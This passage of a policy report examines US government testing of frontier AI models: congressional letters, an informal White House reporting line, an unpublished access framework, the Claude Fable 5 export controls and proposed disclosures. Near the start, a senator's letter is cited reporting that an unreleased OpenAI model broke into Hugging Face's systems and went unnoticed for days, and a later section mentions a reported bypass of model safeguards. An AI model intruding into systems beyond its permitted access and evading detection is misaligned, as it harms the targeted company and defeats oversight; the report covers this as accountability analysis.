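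- Two days later Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Treasury Secretary about models that companies have not released. An OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several days passed before anyone identified it, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).
- On August 13 Khanna asked Lutnick why officials had blocked the center's reports, and requested an answer by September 1.

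No public reply to these letters is readily available. Members of the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas, so an official can ignore their requests with little consequence. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), from the House Science Committee Democrats, records that in October the committee's senior Democrat was still demanding that the Commerce and Energy secretaries comply with earlier requests.

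### The informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. The account fits the plan reported in October for three of the center's officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, but the two stories may share sources.

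Critics fear that White House officials will alter or mute test findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in the institutions that run the tests. The AP story gives no example of anyone changing a finding.

Defenders argue that the center could gain standing and perhaps money. The center cannot delay a release, so its warnings matter only if they reach someone who can act, and a direct line would save the days a memo takes to move up through NIST and the Commerce Department. By November, though, the center still had no permanent director or larger budget despite the attention.

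Both sides should worry that the reporting arrangement is informal. If the center formally reported to a named official, Congress would know whom to question about a change in a finding. Under an informal arrangement, an official can ask for a change by phone, and Lutnick can truthfully tell Congress that the center still belongs to his department.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework for early access under Executive Order 14409 was due by August 1. A White House official said the administration had finished it on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials met AI companies on August 4 to discuss it (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Officials have not published the framework.

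Little is known beyond the outline in the order. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organizations have early access and that there are no public criteria for joining them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British institute, which also tests American models.

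Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Hale's (2026) early September report, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

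The administration has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the rules for access. Knowing when the 30 days begin or how to appeal does not make a company better at hacking.

### Whether it amounts to licensing

A license is permission that a company must have before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. The framework does not meet that definition, because the order disclaims compulsory licensing, sets no penalty, and could not create a new penalty without a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order.

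*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, bases the claim in its title mainly on two events. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, saying it was starting with "a limited preview" at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

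Federal purchasing could also make the tests compulsory. Tillipman explains that an agency can favor bidders whose models have been through the tests, without requiring anyone to take part. Later it can make the tests a condition of bidding, and contractors can pass the condition on to their suppliers. For example, FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical necessity for selling to agencies, and was eventually written into law. So far nobody has pointed to a contract that requires the new AI tests.

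Defenders can answer that OpenAI accepted a delay of about two weeks before releasing its model, a mild burden for a company whose product might help people attack hospitals. They can also point out that both events happened before the administration finished the framework. The events are good evidence of how officials were willing to treat AI companies in June, but weaker evidence of how the framework works.

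The critics explain the incentives better. After June 12, a developer had good reason to think that refusing a request could lead to retaliation. The clearest evidence against this view would be a developer that declined to take part, released a capable model and suffered no retaliation, but no such case is publicly known. Because the rules are unpublished, a company also cannot tell whether it is being asked for more than its competitors.

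### Claude Fable 5

The export controls are also the best available example of how information about a model's risks reaches decision-makers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for general use, on June 9. Three days later, Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

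Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, 18 days after they began.

| Question | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Who assessed the models? | No published account identifies an agency that tested the flaw before the order |
| Who acted? | The Commerce Department, through its export control bureau |
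| On what evidence? | Apparently a tip from another company about a way around the models' safeguards; the government has not published it |
| Did the agencies coordinate? | Unclear; the classified tests were not yet in place |

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is the source for the tip, and it qualifies the account with "apparently". The five senators wrote that officials first cited an undisclosed national security concern, and that someone later described it as a narrow flaw in the safeguards. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for The Wall Street Journal, said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get around protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Ramkumar added that few specifics were public.

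Oddly, the department that acted, Commerce, also houses the government's main civilian tester, CAISI. Commerce could have asked CAISI to reproduce the flaw, measure how much it helped an attacker and compare it with flaws in rival models, and may have done so privately. But seven weeks later the senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, still had to ask which agencies assess risk and which decide.

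Officials could defend their haste. If a flaw lets foreign hackers use a powerful model, waiting for a 30-day review would be foolish, and describing the flaw in public would spread knowledge of it. That risk justifies an emergency power to restrict a model, but it does not explain why the public still does not know, months after the controls ended, whether a government tester confirmed the flaw.

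The secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out that the administration's feud with Anthropic influenced the export order. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models, and a federal judge blocked the label. The Brennan Center notes that some people wondered about a connection, which the administration's allies denied. A dated test result from CAISI or the NSA would have been the obvious way to rebut that suspicion.

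According to RUSI, the White House and Anthropic later began work on a framework for judging how severe such flaws are. That suggests they had no agreed way to judge severity when Lutnick sent the letter. In this case, the tests that agencies had spent two years building seem to have mattered less than a tip from another company and a negotiation.

### What has to be classified

Tillipman would keep secret the prompts, attack methods, detailed scoring rules and threat scenarios. De Mooy would protect specific technical findings but disclose that each review took place, how long it lasted and its outcome. The two proposals are compatible, and the government could follow both and still release a good deal.

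Experience also supports releasing scores. UK AISI, the British government's institute, publishes results on how well open-weight models can hack, including their performance on tasks at four levels of difficulty and in simulated networks. CAISI publishes similar results in its reports on Chinese models. Readers learn that a model can attack a weakly defended network, but not how to carry out the attack.

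Publishing test results is harder to justify for an unreleased American model. If officials reported publicly that it can break into a certain kind of software, foreign spies would learn which AI company to steal from and which software to examine for flaws. The danger falls once the model is on sale and the software company has fixed the flaws, so officials could delay publication instead of forbidding it.

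They could also publish a rough screen that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review. The usual measure is the amount of computing used in training, because a company knows it in advance. De Mooy warns that later, cheaper training can add abilities without crossing a computing threshold, so the screen would have to be used alongside the secret tests.

The European Union's approach is more open. Its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model under published articles of the AI Act and can bring in independent experts. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to cooperate with the office because it is a regulator, so publishing the rules alone does not secure good access.

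### Who can check the tests

Testing can be kept secret from the public and still be open to congressional committees with clearances and to GAO's cleared auditors. The five senators offered to receive part of the answer in a classified annex, so classification alone doesn't justify refusing them.

Moving the center's supervision toward the White House makes this kind of checking harder. Presidents of both parties have resisted giving Congress their advisers' communications, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest aides. Commerce officials, by contrast, testify routinely, and the department's inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary.

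Courts are unlikely to provide the missing oversight. The order gives developers no enforceable rights, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but few companies would sue a government that is also a large customer. Tillipman expects that a bidder could challenge the visible terms of a contract but not the classified test behind them.

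### Who is free to report bad news

An auditor with a security clearance can examine only what the testers wrote down, and they may hesitate to put some findings in writing. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility toward Anthropic. The next director knows the job can end the same way. The AP's anonymous sources feared repercussions for people still at the center, which also suggests that testers have reason to be cautious, though former officials often ask for anonymity.

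Federal law protects Commerce employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, but they have to report classified findings through approved channels such as an inspector general. NSA employees have narrower protections and would normally report to their inspector general or the intelligence committees.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of two testers, that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a tester misses 20% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. Of 100 models, about 86 or 87 get a clean report, and one of those is dangerous, so a model with a clean report has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If officials then change half of the alarming reports to clean ones, about 93 models have clean reports and three of those are dangerous. The chance rises to 3.2%, almost three times as high, although the test is as accurate as before.

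An official could exaggerate a modest finding about a developer they dislike as easily as they could bury a serious one about a developer they favor. The White House's harshest known action was against an American company it was fighting in court, although critics mostly expect it to protect the industry. Publishing results for all the leading models on the same terms would make both kinds of bias easier to see.

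Developers could publish federal findings in their own safety documents. But they have little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones, and the government's goodwill is now valuable to them.

### What disclosure would settle

No single document would show that the tests are sound, because a test can be well designed and still have no influence, or be badly designed and scrupulously reported. The useful disclosures answer separate doubts:

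1. **The access rules.** The text of the framework, with the technical parts removed, would show when the 30 days start, who can extend them and how a developer can appeal. That would go a long way toward settling the dispute about licensing.
2. **A yearly count.** De Mooy asks for the number of models reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. The count should include companies that declined, and what happened to them.
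3. **The Fable 5 record.** Congress needs to know who tested the flaw, on what date and with what result, and whether Lutnick had the result before he sent the letter.
4. **The changes to each report.** Cleared staff in Congress could compare the testers' first complete version with the one that reached the White House, and see who asked for each change.
5. **Repeat tests.** Cleared outsiders could rerun a random sample of past tests and check the threshold against what the models did after release.

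The fourth item needs protection against someone secretly replacing the first version. Testers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their report on the day they finish it. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the report. Adding some random text to the report first would keep the code from revealing anything about the contents. An auditor could later use the code to confirm that the report on file is the original. This would not catch an official who pressured the testers before they finished.

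Repeat tests by outsiders would be the most direct evidence of quality, but they would take time to become convincing. If outsiders reran 20 tests and reached the same conclusion every time, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 14%. They would also have to write some new tasks, because rerunning flawed questions would reproduce the flaws.
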